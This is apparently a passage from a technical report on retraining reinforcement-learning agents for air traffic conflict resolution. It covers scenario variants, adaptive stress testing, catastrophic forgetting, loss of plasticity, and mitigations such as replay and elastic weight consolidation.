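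Some quantities should vary together. A change of wind affects all three ground speeds, and the possible speeds depend on the aircraft type. The forecast wind should also differ from the actual wind. Pepper and colleagues show the agent only the forecast, not the simulated "true" wind. They also vary how each aircraft climbs and descends, because an agent trained without this variation can learn the simulation's noise-free trajectories and do badly in real traffic. Saving the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, lets developers recreate any variant.

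### Flyable and solvable variants

Some random variants will be physically impossible. Pepper and colleagues limit this by drawing speed, thrust and drag from recorded flights and then applying BADA's energy equations, so a simulated aircraft cannot climb faster than its energy allows.

The agent's own manoeuvres must also be flyable. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained an agent for a Cessna Caravan in a simulator that deliberately limited turns to 3 degrees per second, although the aircraft can manage 5. Connecting the agent's commands directly to the aircraft's controller was still unreliable and caused oscillations, so the team converted the commands into a path of waypoints for the existing controller to follow.

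A flyable variant can still contain a conflict that the agent cannot avoid. Osipychev and colleagues placed two aircraft on an imaginary circle, both heading for its centre, to make conflicts likely. Their agent avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 random cases. In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. An agent learns little from such cases because every action leads to a bad outcome.

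Developers can search the available manoeuvres for one that resolves the conflict, and start the scenario a minute earlier if none does. *FREA* (2024) uses a related check when generating road scenarios, producing near misses that the tested car can still escape.

Developers should keep some recorded encounters, along with all their variants, out of training so they can test on them later. Testing an agent on one variant of a merge after training it on thousands of other variants of the same merge would mostly measure memorization.

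### Searching for failures near the recorded one

Random sampling finds failures that occur in 3% of variants, but it is slow to find those that occur in one in a million. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. A second learning agent controls the disturbances, such as an unexpected turn by another aircraft, and learns which sequence makes the tested system fail.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the search agent three kinds of reward:

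- at each step, log p, where p is the probability (or probability density) of the disturbance it chose
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the tested system failed
- at the end, −d if it did not fail, where d is the miss distance

The miss distance guides the search towards failures, and the log terms guide it towards likely ones. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. A failure that needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, scores −6.9 before the bonus, and one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001 scores −9.2. The first therefore ranks higher in the search, because it is ten times as likely.

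Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and found them in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in two-aircraft encounters.

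One of the three-aircraft failures shows why two-aircraft scenarios are not enough. ACAS X coordinates aircraft two at a time, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. They then followed the same climb rate, so they stayed at the same height as each other while they converged. The developers already knew of this problem, which suggests that the search was finding real weaknesses.

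Developers could apply the method to the merge by starting every search from the reconstructed positions, letting the search agent vary the pilots' responses and the wind, and counting a loss of separation as a failure. The results would depend on the probabilities they assign to those variations. Lee and colleagues found collisions in which one aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards another, and considered these even rarer than their model predicted. A search that finds no failure is inconclusive, because it may have missed one.

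A differential version of the search runs two systems on the same encounters and rewards finding cases where one fails and the other does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. From 2,700 starting encounters, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. Developers could use the same method to compare an agent before and after retraining and find conflicts that only the new version gets wrong.

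Failures found by a search can be used for further training. In *SPHINX* (2026), which addresses automated driving, a generator looks for realistic scenarios that the current policy handles badly, and the policy then trains on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls balancing dangerous and plausible scenarios the central challenge of such methods. Training for a conflict-resolution agent should still include ordinary variants and replayed old scenarios, or the agent may learn to treat every merge as an emergency.

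### Raising the difficulty in stages

Developers can present the finished scenarios in random order or as a curriculum, from easy to hard. Li and colleagues raised the traffic density and the safety penalties in stages and reported that this cut the number of training steps by about 14%.

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, used a curriculum for a different problem, steering a simulated drone past moving obstacles to a destination while an attacker falsifies its satellite position. The obstacles and routes do not introduce new kinds of conflict geometry. Unlike lifelong learning, the method is also meant to avoid retraining for each new attack.

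The team started with an agent already trained against interference with its actions. They then distorted its observations in the direction that most harmed its policy, raising the strength of the distortion from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25. At each stage, they compared the agent's learning errors with those from the previous stage. A learning error is the bracketed term in the Q-update, the gap between outcome and prediction. To compare two batches of equal size, the program sorts the errors in each and averages the differences between matching positions. For example, errors of 1, 2 and 6 differ from errors of 2, 4 and 9 by 1, 2 and 3, so the distance between the batches is 2. Training reduces this distance so that the value estimates do not shift abruptly between stages.

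In the revised version of the study, the adapted agent completed 99 to 100% of missions under a fixed false position not seen in training. The best robust baseline, an agent hardened against interference by another method, completed 20 to 24%. An ordinary agent without this hardening did better than that baseline but much worse than the adapted agent. A mission counted as complete if the drone reached its destination within 500 steps, even if it had come too close to an obstacle, so these rates don't measure safety.

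In a separate test that counted conflicts, with eight obstacles and a small position error, the adapted agent had fewer on average than the agent it started from. Steps of 0.25 also led to higher rewards than steps of 1 or 2. This is some reason to try small steps with new geometries, for example by shortening the gap between A and C gradually from 100 seconds to 70. The adaptation took 2.35 hours on one computer, so repeating the experiment with different traffic would take little computing time. Matching the errors may carry over less well, because sorting discards which situation produced which error, so two batches can match perfectly even if the agent has become worse at merges and better at crossings.

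### What can corrupt the data

**Simulator error.** Pepper and colleagues compared a week of real traffic with their simulator's most likely predictions. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error was 17 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in descent rate. Standard BADA had larger errors, of 23 knots and 1,009 feet per minute. An error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes adds up to 1,132 feet, which is more than the vertical separation minimum, so an agent could learn a descent that keeps aircraft separated in the simulator but not in real traffic.

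Because few serious encounters are recorded, developers may generate thousands of variants from one merge. These variants all share its sector, its aircraft types and any mistake in the reconstruction. They can also dominate training if developers make 10,000 variants of a serious encounter and 100 of each routine one. Limiting the number of variants per recording reduces this imbalance, but only more recordings can show whether the reconstructed encounter was typical.

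In the recorded merge, the aircraft passed 5.2 miles apart because a controller intervened. A search for aircraft closer than 5 miles would miss it, and a model trained on the tracks alone might learn that such merges need no intervention. Developers can avoid this by selecting encounters based on the closest approach predicted before any controller instruction.

Interventions also distort the agent's measured success rate. Suppose controllers take over the hardest 20 of 100 conflicts and the agent resolves 78 of the other 80, for a recorded success rate of 97.5%. If it would have resolved only 10 of the 20, its success rate across all 100 would have been 88%. The 20 conflicts missing from its record are also the ones it most needs to practise.

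Once an agent is in service, its manoeuvres become part of the recordings. If it always turns aircraft right, as Pham and colleagues' agent did in their plotted examples, new recordings will contain many right turns and little evidence about left ones. A new version trained on them could learn to do the same. The agent's manoeuvres also cause new conflicts later, so the traffic changes even if airline schedules do not.

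Simulators can hide this effect. Pepper and colleagues simulate aircraft within selected sectors and replay recorded traffic outside them. A replayed aircraft keeps to its recorded path even if the agent has just sent another aircraft towards it. The intruder in Osipychev and colleagues' training never reacts either. Developers can test for this by giving the other aircraft policies that respond and checking whether the agent's preferred manoeuvre still works. They should also record which version of the agent gave each instruction, and keep recordings from before the agent entered service for comparison.

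## Why retraining can erase earlier skills, and how to measure it

Once developers have generated thousands of variants of a new merge, the simplest next step is to train the agent only on them. The agent will probably learn the merge, but this training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills it learned earlier.

### How new training overwrites old skills

Most of a neural network's weights affect how it handles both head-on conflicts and merges. At each training step, the algorithm calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. It calculates the error only from the cases in the current batch. If the batch contains no head-on conflicts, ruining the head-on manoeuvre adds nothing to the error, so the algorithm does nothing to prevent it.

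An agent with two weights can show the effect. It turns right by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ degrees, and a negative result means a left turn. The input x₁ is always 1, and x₂ is 1 if the intruder is merging and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct turn is 10 degrees right in a head-on conflict and 10 degrees left in a merging conflict. Training on head-on conflicts has produced the weights 10 and 0, so the agent also turns 10 degrees right in a merging conflict, an error of 20 degrees.

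Developers now retrain it on the merge alone. Each step lowers each weight by the product of the error, that weight's input and a step size of 0.25. Both inputs are 1, so the first step lowers both weights by 5.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Turn in the merge | Turn in a head-on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10 | 0 | 10° right | 10° right |
| After 1 step | 5 | −5 | None | 5° right |
| After 2 steps | 2.5 | −7.5 | 5° left | 2.5° right |
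| After 3 steps | 1.25 | −8.75 | 7.5° left | 1.25° right |
| After many steps | 0 | −10 | 10° left | None |
| Weights that solve both | 10 | −20 | 10° left | 10° right |

The agent ends up handling merges perfectly but making no manoeuvre in head-on conflicts. The last row shows that even this tiny agent could perform both skills. The last two rows handle merging cases equally well, so training on those cases alone stopped at the pair of weights closer to where it started. With both kinds of conflict in every batch, the same algorithm would reach the weights in the last row.

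*Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes conflicting gradients as a major cause of forgetting. Gradients conflict when a step that reduces the error on the new task increases it on an old one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed checking for this by taking the dot product of the new task's gradient and the gradient on stored old cases, with a negative result serving as a warning. Before the second step in the table, the merging gradient is (10, 10) and the head-on gradient is (−5, 0), so the dot product is −50. Before the first step, the head-on error is zero, so its gradient and the dot product are also zero. The check therefore gives no warning, even though the step halves the head-on turn. The check assumes small steps, and this step is too large.

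Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also showed how much the order of training matters. They trained a network on 20 tasks of recognising handwritten digits, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After five passes through the data, the network reached 89% accuracy if the tasks were shuffled together and 43% if they came one after another. Extra passes raised accuracy when the tasks were shuffled, but lowered it from 53% after a single pass when they came in sequence.

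More data on each new task can hurt in the same way. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) trained a network on six digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and showed it every image once. Raising the number of images per task from 1,500 to 5,000 lowered the final average accuracy from 72.5% to 57.9%. The effect may be larger or smaller in aircraft conflicts, but this result is a reason not to assume that retraining on 10,000 variants of a merge is safer than retraining on 1,000.

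### When an agent can no longer learn

Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new after long training. An agent could keep a 99.8% success rate on every old geometry and still reach only 85% on the latest one. Developers can check whether the new geometry is hard by training a fresh network on the same scenarios. If the fresh network reaches 99%, the lower score is due to the old network rather than the geometry.

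The decline can be severe. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. The network memorised the first set perfectly, but after about 50 sets it did no better than guessing. When Liu and Mou blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Steps of 50% helped much less. Like Panda and colleagues' results, this supports introducing a new geometry in stages. It also suggests that the usual experiments exaggerate the danger for aircraft agents, because a new merge has far more in common with old conflicts than one set of random labels has with another.

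Researchers do not agree on what causes plasticity loss. *SingularClip* (2026) lists several candidates, including neurons that respond to almost no inputs, accumulated gradients from earlier tasks that point the wrong way, and weights that grow until each training step is too small to matter. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) attributes it to the loss of directions in which a network can learn quickly. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms that cause it in reinforcement learning and proposes reweighting training samples as a remedy. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), published two months later, still found no clear consensus. In its experiments, larger models lost plasticity later, and models lost it even when the mix of training data never changed.

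Noise can also affect plasticity loss, and developers of conflict-resolution agents deliberately add it to their simulators. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with noisy observations and actions. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in the harder tasks but help prevent it in easier settings. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the loss also depends on how widely an agent varies its actions during training.

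An agent retrained twice a year would take 25 years to go through 50 updates. But Bordne and Biedenkapp saw the most pronounced loss of plasticity early in training, so an agent could already have lost some before its first update. Methods that preserve plasticity, such as resetting part of the network, made learning more robust in their two harder tasks. In an agent already in use, a reset could also erase old skills, which developers would then have to teach again.

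### The performance matrix

To track both problems, developers can test the agent on every task after every round of training. Here a task is one conflict geometry. R(j,i) is the performance on task i after training on task j, so each row of the matrix is a version of the agent and each column is a geometry. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced this matrix along with two summary measures. For T tasks, backward transfer is

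BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], summed over i = 1 to T − 1

It compares the final performance on each old task with the performance just after the agent learned it. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is

FWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ [R(i−1,i) − b(i)], summed over i = 2 to T

where b(i) is the performance of an untrained agent on task i. It measures how much earlier training helps with a task before the agent has practised it.

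Suppose an agent learns four geometries in turn, with these invented success rates:

| After training on | Head-on | Crossing | Overtaking | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 99.9% | 80.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Crossing | 99.9% | 99.8% | 69.0% | 78.0% |
| Overtaking | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91.0% |
| Merging | 97.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

Head-on success ends 2 percentage points lower than it began, and crossing and overtaking do not change, so backward transfer is (−2 + 0 + 0) / 3, or −0.67 points. If an untrained agent succeeds half the time in every geometry, forward transfer is (30 + 19 + 41) / 3, or 30 points. The diagonal values show how well the agent learned each geometry when it trained on it. If those values fell over many updates, and fresh networks did not have the same difficulty, that would indicate loss of plasticity.

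Published figures are hard to compare because definitions vary. *FreeMOCA* (2026) defines forward transfer as the average of all entries above the diagonal, which gives 73.3% for this matrix instead of 30 points. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term mainly for how quickly an agent learns each new task compared with an agent that learns it from scratch. The matrix cannot show this. The survey's main measure of forgetting ignores improvements. If crossing success had risen by 2 points and head-on success had fallen by 2, backward transfer would be zero, but the survey's measure would show an average loss of 0.67 points.

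*Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a paper on training robots, also reports performance on tasks that never appear in training. Developers of aircraft agents could similarly exclude the same conflict geometry from every update and use it to check whether the agent's ability to handle unfamiliar conflicts improves or declines.

### A better average with more head-on failures

The last two rows of the matrix show the agent before and after its merging update. Suppose head-on conflicts make up 10% of traffic, crossing 60%, overtaking 25% and merging 5%:

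| Geometry | Success before | Success after | Failures per 100,000 conflicts before | Failures per 100,000 conflicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 99.9% | 97.9% | 10 | 210 |
| Crossing | 99.8% | 99.8% | 120 | 120 |
| Overtaking | 99.7% | 99.7% | 75 | 75 |
| Merging | 91.0% | 99.5% | 450 | 25 |
| All traffic | 99.35% | 99.57% | 655 | 430 |

The update reduced failures by about a third on average, but head-on failures rose 21-fold. Backward transfer is negative, as expected when an earlier skill is lost, but a value of −0.67 points gives little indication of how large that increase is.

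The update prevents 425 merging failures but causes 200 head-on ones, so it does net harm if a head-on failure is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a merging one. That is quite plausible, because a head-on conflict leaves far less time for somebody to step in. Two aircraft flying at 480 knots on a collision course cover the last 5 miles between them in under 19 seconds if they meet head-on, and in about 72 seconds if they converge at 30 degrees.

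Developers should therefore report results separately for each geometry and, within each geometry, by severity. The distance at closest approach is a good first measure of severity, because 210 losses of separation at 4.8 miles are much less serious than 210 at half a mile. The time left when the agent's manoeuvre fails also matters. Each geometry needs enough test cases of its own, since a test with 100 head-on conflicts would produce only about two failures after this update, and those could easily be mistaken for chance.

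An agent's success rate can stay the same after retraining even if its decisions change. Gaurav (2020), in *Safety-Oriented Stability Biases for Continual Learning*, warns that a safety-critical system may keep a good average while replacing certified decisions with unchecked ones. The crossing row has 120 failures both before and after retraining, but they could be in different conflicts. Gaurav measures retention in image classifiers as the share of predictions on the first task that stay the same after training on the second. A similar count of unchanged manoeuvres would show developers where to look, but it would not measure safety, because a different manoeuvre can work just as well.

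### Does a very different geometry cause more forgetting?

It would help to know in advance which new geometries put old skills at risk. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a University College London master's thesis made public in August 2026, Graham (2023) looked for a link between forgetting and how much tasks differ. Graham's agent had to cross a map of connected points from west to east in as few steps as possible. It learned by the Q-update but stored its values in a table instead of a neural network.

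In each of 100 trials at three levels of map complexity, the agent trained for 2,500 episodes on one map and 2,500 on an altered version, then went back to the first. Graham measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps the agent needed on the first map, and the difference between maps as the average of two rescaled distances. The Wasserstein distance measures how much area would have to move to turn one map's regions into the other's. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on one map to the nearest point on the other.

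Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity on its own. On average, forgetting was higher for very similar and very different maps than for those in between. But this pattern appeared only at the two lower levels of complexity, few maps were at the extremes, and individual results ranged from almost no change to about 7,000 steps more or fewer.

The study's design makes a real effect hard to detect. Its forgetting measure uses an absolute value, so it counts improvement as forgetting, and the agent chose its moves partly at random during testing. The agent's task depended only on which points were connected, which neither distance measures directly. Graham would have preferred to count the changes needed to turn one map into the other, but this took too much computation. The agent also stored its values in a table, which has no shared weights, so learning the value of a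 move in one place does not directly change the values elsewhere. The study is weak evidence for or against the effect in neural networks.

Experiments with neural networks have produced different results on how task similarity affects forgetting. Cao and colleagues found that forgetting grew with the difference between tasks. Backward transfer was 0.6 points when the last digit task scrambled the pixels in the same way as the first, and −5.5 points when it scrambled them all differently. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) found that forgetting could be worst at intermediate similarity.

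Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, helps to reconcile these results by separating two kinds of similarity. Let a be the correlation between the inputs of two tasks and b the correlation between the outputs they require. For a simple linear network that learns one task and then the other, Hiratani derived

retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

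A value of 1 means the network still performs the first task perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than before any training.

| Inputs | Required outputs | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Same (a = 1) | Same (b = 1) | 1 |
| Half similar (a = 0.5) | Same (b = 1) | 0.94 |
| Unrelated (a = 0) | Any | 1 |
| Same (a = 1) | Unrelated (b = 0) | −1 |
| Same (a = 1) | Opposite (b = −1) | −3 |

When two tasks require the same outputs, forgetting is mild, and it is worst when their inputs are moderately similar. Forgetting is serious when the inputs look alike but the required outputs differ. Hiratani did not analyse opposite outputs in detail, but a simple example shows their effect. An agent that turns 10 degrees left when it should turn 10 degrees right is wrong by 20 degrees, while an agent that does nothing is wrong by 10, so turning the wrong way gives four times the squared error.

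*Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for deep networks. In a simplified form of its theory, forgetting equals 2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity), where relevant features are the parts of the input that determine the answer and the rule is how the answer depends on them. Two tasks with the same relevant features and the same rule cause no forgetting. If the rules are opposite instead, forgetting is 2 × (1 − (−1)) = 4, the same fourfold error.

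### Conflicts that look alike but need opposite turns

Aircraft can easily meet in this way. In the first example of this report, a northbound intruder starts 36 miles south of own aircraft's eastbound track. Suppose it starts 44 miles south instead, and nothing else changes:

| Intruder starts | No turn | 10° right turn | 10° left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 miles south | 2.8 miles | 7.5 miles | 1.9 miles |
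| 44 miles south | 2.8 miles | 2.4 miles | 8.0 miles |

The two conflicts differ by 8 miles in one input, but they require opposite turns. In the first, own aircraft should turn right to pass behind the intruder. In the second, it crosses first and should turn left to move further ahead.

Retraining on the second conflict alone could therefore teach the agent to turn left in both. The theories of Hiratani and of Shan and colleagues do not predict how often this would happen, because they describe simplified networks, and a conflict-resolution agent can also change speed or level. A large network should be able to learn both turns if it practises both. The theories do suggest that the old conflicts most at risk are those that closely resemble the new one.

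A novelty detector that uses only relative speed and the angle between headings cannot distinguish two conflicts in which both values are the same. Developers can instead search the old scenarios for those whose inputs are close to those of the new scenarios but whose best manoeuvre is different. They should add these old scenarios to the retraining data and report the agent's results on them separately from its results on other crossings.

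## Retraining methods that keep earlier skills

Adding old conflicts that resemble the new one to the retraining data protects only the skills most closely related to the new conflict. To protect the others, developers can train on old scenarios of every kind, limit how much the weights change, or leave the old policy intact and add new components around it.

Two searches of the preprint literature found no study that retrained an aircraft conflict-resolution agent on a sequence of new geometries and measured what it forgot. Most of the evidence comes from video games, simulated cars and simulated robots. The nearest aviation case is *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (2024), whose agents handled in-flight contingencies instead of conflicts. The agents forgot between curriculum stages, and the team doubled the replay buffer from 4 to 8 million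 steps.

### Training on old and new scenarios together

The simplest method is to add the new geometry to the original training set. Developers generate scenarios for every geometry, old and new, and a program picks one at random for each episode. Nearly every batch then contains some head-on conflicts, which protects the agent's skill at resolving them.

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) note in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* that researchers often avoid forgetting in this way, which takes a massive amount of computing. They compared separate, simultaneous and sequential training on three tasks in a 3D game environment. One network trained on all three tasks at once did about as well as three separate networks. When the network trained on the tasks in rotation, its performance on each one dropped as soon as training moved to the next. Since one network could learn all three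 tasks together, the loss came from the order of training.

Retraining on every geometry seen so far takes more training with each update. If each geometry needs the same amount, the twentieth update takes 20 times as much training as the new geometry alone. All 20 updates together take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units of training, compared with 20 if each update covered only the new geometry.

Developers also have to choose the starting weights. A fresh network has lost no plasticity, but its decisions may differ from the old agent's in any conflict. Continuing from the current weights probably leaves more decisions unchanged and needs less training, but it doesn't restore any plasticity the network has lost.

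Joint training fails when an encounter geometry is missing from the training data or too rare in it. If climbing intruders appear in one episode in 10,000, most batches will contain none, and the agent may lose the ability to handle them almost as if developers had left those episodes out.

### Replay

Replay saves computing by reusing stored experience. The program records what the agent observed, did and received as reward in old scenarios, then mixes these records into each new training batch. CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay), a method by Rolnick and colleagues, uses replay, usually with equal amounts of new and old experience.

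Because an earlier policy produced the old records, CLEAR weights each one by the current policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability. If the old policy turned right 40% of the time in some situation and the current one does so 10% of the time, a record of a right turn there counts a quarter as much. The algorithm caps this ratio so that a few records can't have too much influence on training.

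These are the average rewards over the whole of training, with the three tasks in rotation unless stated otherwise:

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| No protection | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR, half new and half old | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR, three quarters new | 30.3 | 7.8 | 17.9 |
| CLEAR, old records only | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

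The last row shows that too much replay makes an agent learn new tasks slowly. If the agent learns only from the buffer, new records are at first a small part of what it samples.

The buffer can be much smaller than the full history. In a run of 900 million frames, a buffer of 50 million worked about as well as one of 450 million, and one of 5 million led to slightly more forgetting. CLEAR chooses which records to keep by reservoir sampling. Once a buffer of size B is full, the nth record enters with probability B/n and replaces a randomly chosen record in the buffer. Every past record is then equally likely to still be there, whereas a buffer that discards the oldest records first eventually loses every record of the earliest tasks.

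This test was easier than a series of aircraft updates because each task came round again and the agent could relearn it. An aircraft agent should not have to relearn head-on conflicts after each release. Tasks also repeated in the team's comparison on six Atari games. CLEAR had a higher average score than elastic weight consolidation, a method that restricts weight changes, in five of the six games. But training with no protection against forgetting beat CLEAR in two games, partly because it recovered quickly when a game returned.

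### Copying the old agent's answers

CLEAR also penalises the network for answering old cases differently than before. For each old case, it adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old policy μ and the current policy π:

divergence = Σ μ(a) ln[μ(a) / π(a)], summed over the actions a

Suppose the old agent, in a head-on conflict, turned right with probability 0.9, turned left with probability 0.05 and flew straight with probability 0.05. If retraining changes these to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the divergence is 0.017. If it changes them to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.37, so the penalty is about 22 times as large. A similar term penalises changes in the value estimates. Without these two terms, CLEAR's score on the keys-and-doors task fell from 18.1 to 16.6.

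Rolnick and colleagues stored the old agent's outputs, but developers who retrain offline still have the old agent as a frozen model. They can run it on newly simulated conflicts and train the new agent to match its outputs. This doesn't require the old reward function or the original training data, which helps if another company trained the old agent. The only extra computation is one run of the old network per case.

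Copying preserves mistakes as well as skills. An agent trained only on the crossing from 36 miles south might also turn right in the crossing from 44 miles south, and copying that answer would work against the update. Developers can avoid this by copying only the answers that kept the aircraft apart in simulation. Rolnick and colleagues warn that copying can also be harmful when the available actions change. An old agent that could only turn gives speed changes a probability of zero, so the copying penalty would discourage the new agent from using them.

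### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) works without any old scenarios once the old training is over. At that point, a program estimates how much each weight matters to the old task. It takes the agent's own decisions on that task, calculates how the logarithm of each decision's probability would change with the weight, squares the result and averages it. This gives the importance Fᵢ, the diagonal of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix. Training on the new task then minimises

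total error = new-task error + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old training and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The two-weight agent from the previous section, which had to add a 10-degree left turn for merges to its 10-degree right turn for head-on conflicts, shows when this works. Its second weight has no effect in a head-on conflict, so the importance of that weight is zero. Taking half the squared turning error as the new-task error, retraining ends as follows:

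| λF₁ | λF₂ | Turn in the merge | Turn in a head-on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10° left | None |
| 1 | 0 | 10° left | 10° right |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.0° left | 0.5° right |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3° left | 3.3° right |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7° right | 8.3° right |

With the correct importances, the penalty leads training to the weights that solve both conflicts. Stopping early would be a mistake because, with the same step size as before, the head-on turn drops to 3.75 degrees before it recovers.

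The last three rows cover the case where both weights matter equally to old skills. Under a weak penalty the agent loses the head-on turn, and under a strong one it keeps most of that turn but turns the wrong way in the merge. No value of λ produces both turns. Large networks have more weights available for new skills, but many of those weights are also used for several skills.

EWC needs little memory. For each old task, it stores two numbers per weight: the weight's value and its importance. An online variant merges the importances into a running sum, so it stores only two numbers per weight in total. At each new task, this variant multiplies the old sum by a factor γ below 1, so older tasks gradually lose influence.

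### Four ways to park a car

*Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nolle, Cusack and colleagues, 2025) and *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on a simulated car. The car had to learn perpendicular parking, then diagonal parking at 25 degrees, then at 50 degrees, and finally parallel parking. The tasks differed only in the angle of the spaces, and each lasted 500,000 steps. The researchers tuned the reward and the training settings on perpendicular parking alone, to imitate developers who don't know what the agent will face later.

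The 2025 study used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that learns from its latest experience and then discards it. PPO mastered each of the first three tasks in turn but forgot each one after training moved on. The 2026 study added Drama and SAC (soft actor-critic). Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent inside it, forgot in the same way. SAC, which learns from a replay buffer of past experience, retained perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million.

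The timing fits the size of SAC's buffer, which held one million steps and discarded the oldest first. At step 1.25 million, the buffer still held 250,000 steps from perpendicular parking, but by step 1.5 million it held none. Pham and colleagues' aircraft agent also had a replay memory that discarded old samples, so it would probably still handle an old conflict geometry for a while and then lose that ability.

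With EWC, PPO forgot a little less. These are its transfer scores in percentage points:

| EWC setting | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| No EWC | −90.4 | 5.8 |
| λ = 0.5, γ = 0.9 | −81.8 | 6.7 |
| λ = 1, γ = 0.9 | −81.3 | 6.2 |
| λ = 10, γ = 0.9 | −82.0 | 3.1 |
| λ = 1, γ = 0.5 | −76.4 | 6.2 |
| λ = 1, γ = 0.1 | −77.3 | 6.2 |

Even the best setting left a loss of 76 points. Raising λ from 1 to 10 did not reduce forgetting, but it halved forward transfer, perhaps because a less flexible network learns new tasks less easily.

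Mixing the tasks worked far better. The program chose one of the four at random after every episode, for 2 million steps in all, so each task still received about 500,000. With all three algorithms, a single network trained this way reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on only one task.

Parallel parking was weak even when an agent trained only on that task. PPO levelled off at about 60% after a million steps. The reward penalised any difference between the car's heading and the target heading, so a car that was parallel to the space but facing the other way had to turn around. After the team changed the reward to accept both directions, the car stopped beside the space, and it learned to park only after they also changed the training settings. Replay cannot help with a failure like this because there is no earlier skill to preserve. Similarly, a reward designed for crossing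 conflicts could be unsuitable for a new conflict geometry.

Task order also affected learning. When PPO started with parallel parking in the 2025 study, it learned none of the four tasks successfully. In the original order, the important weights after each task were largely the ones that had been important for perpendicular parking, which suggests that the network kept reusing its first solution even where a different one would have been better.

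Nolle and colleagues point out that mixed training requires developers to know the future tasks. This is a serious objection to using it for an agent that learns in service, but a much weaker one for offline retraining, where developers already know the new geometry and need only the old ones to mix with it.

### Leaving the old policy intact

Developers can prevent changes to an old skill by freezing the weights behind it and adding a module, a new set of weights that trains only on the new geometry. Nolle and colleagues say such methods can prevent forgetting completely but make the network grow with each task.

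A selector must still choose the module for each conflict, and its errors can undo the benefit. Suppose the old module resolves 99.9% of head-on conflicts, but the selector sends 1% of them to a module trained on merging traffic, which resolves only half of those. The failure rate for head-on conflicts rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, even though the old module's weights haven't changed.

A selector can follow rules or learn from data. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, built agents in BlueSky-Gym with readable rules that show whether the agent is prioritizing its route or evasion. Hamm designed them to make decisions easier to understand and did not test whether the design helps an agent retain skills. The *Review of Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Conflict Resolution* describes a learned alternative, an ensemble that decides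 which of two pre-trained policies to trust in each situation. A learned selector can also forget, so developers would have to retest it after every update.

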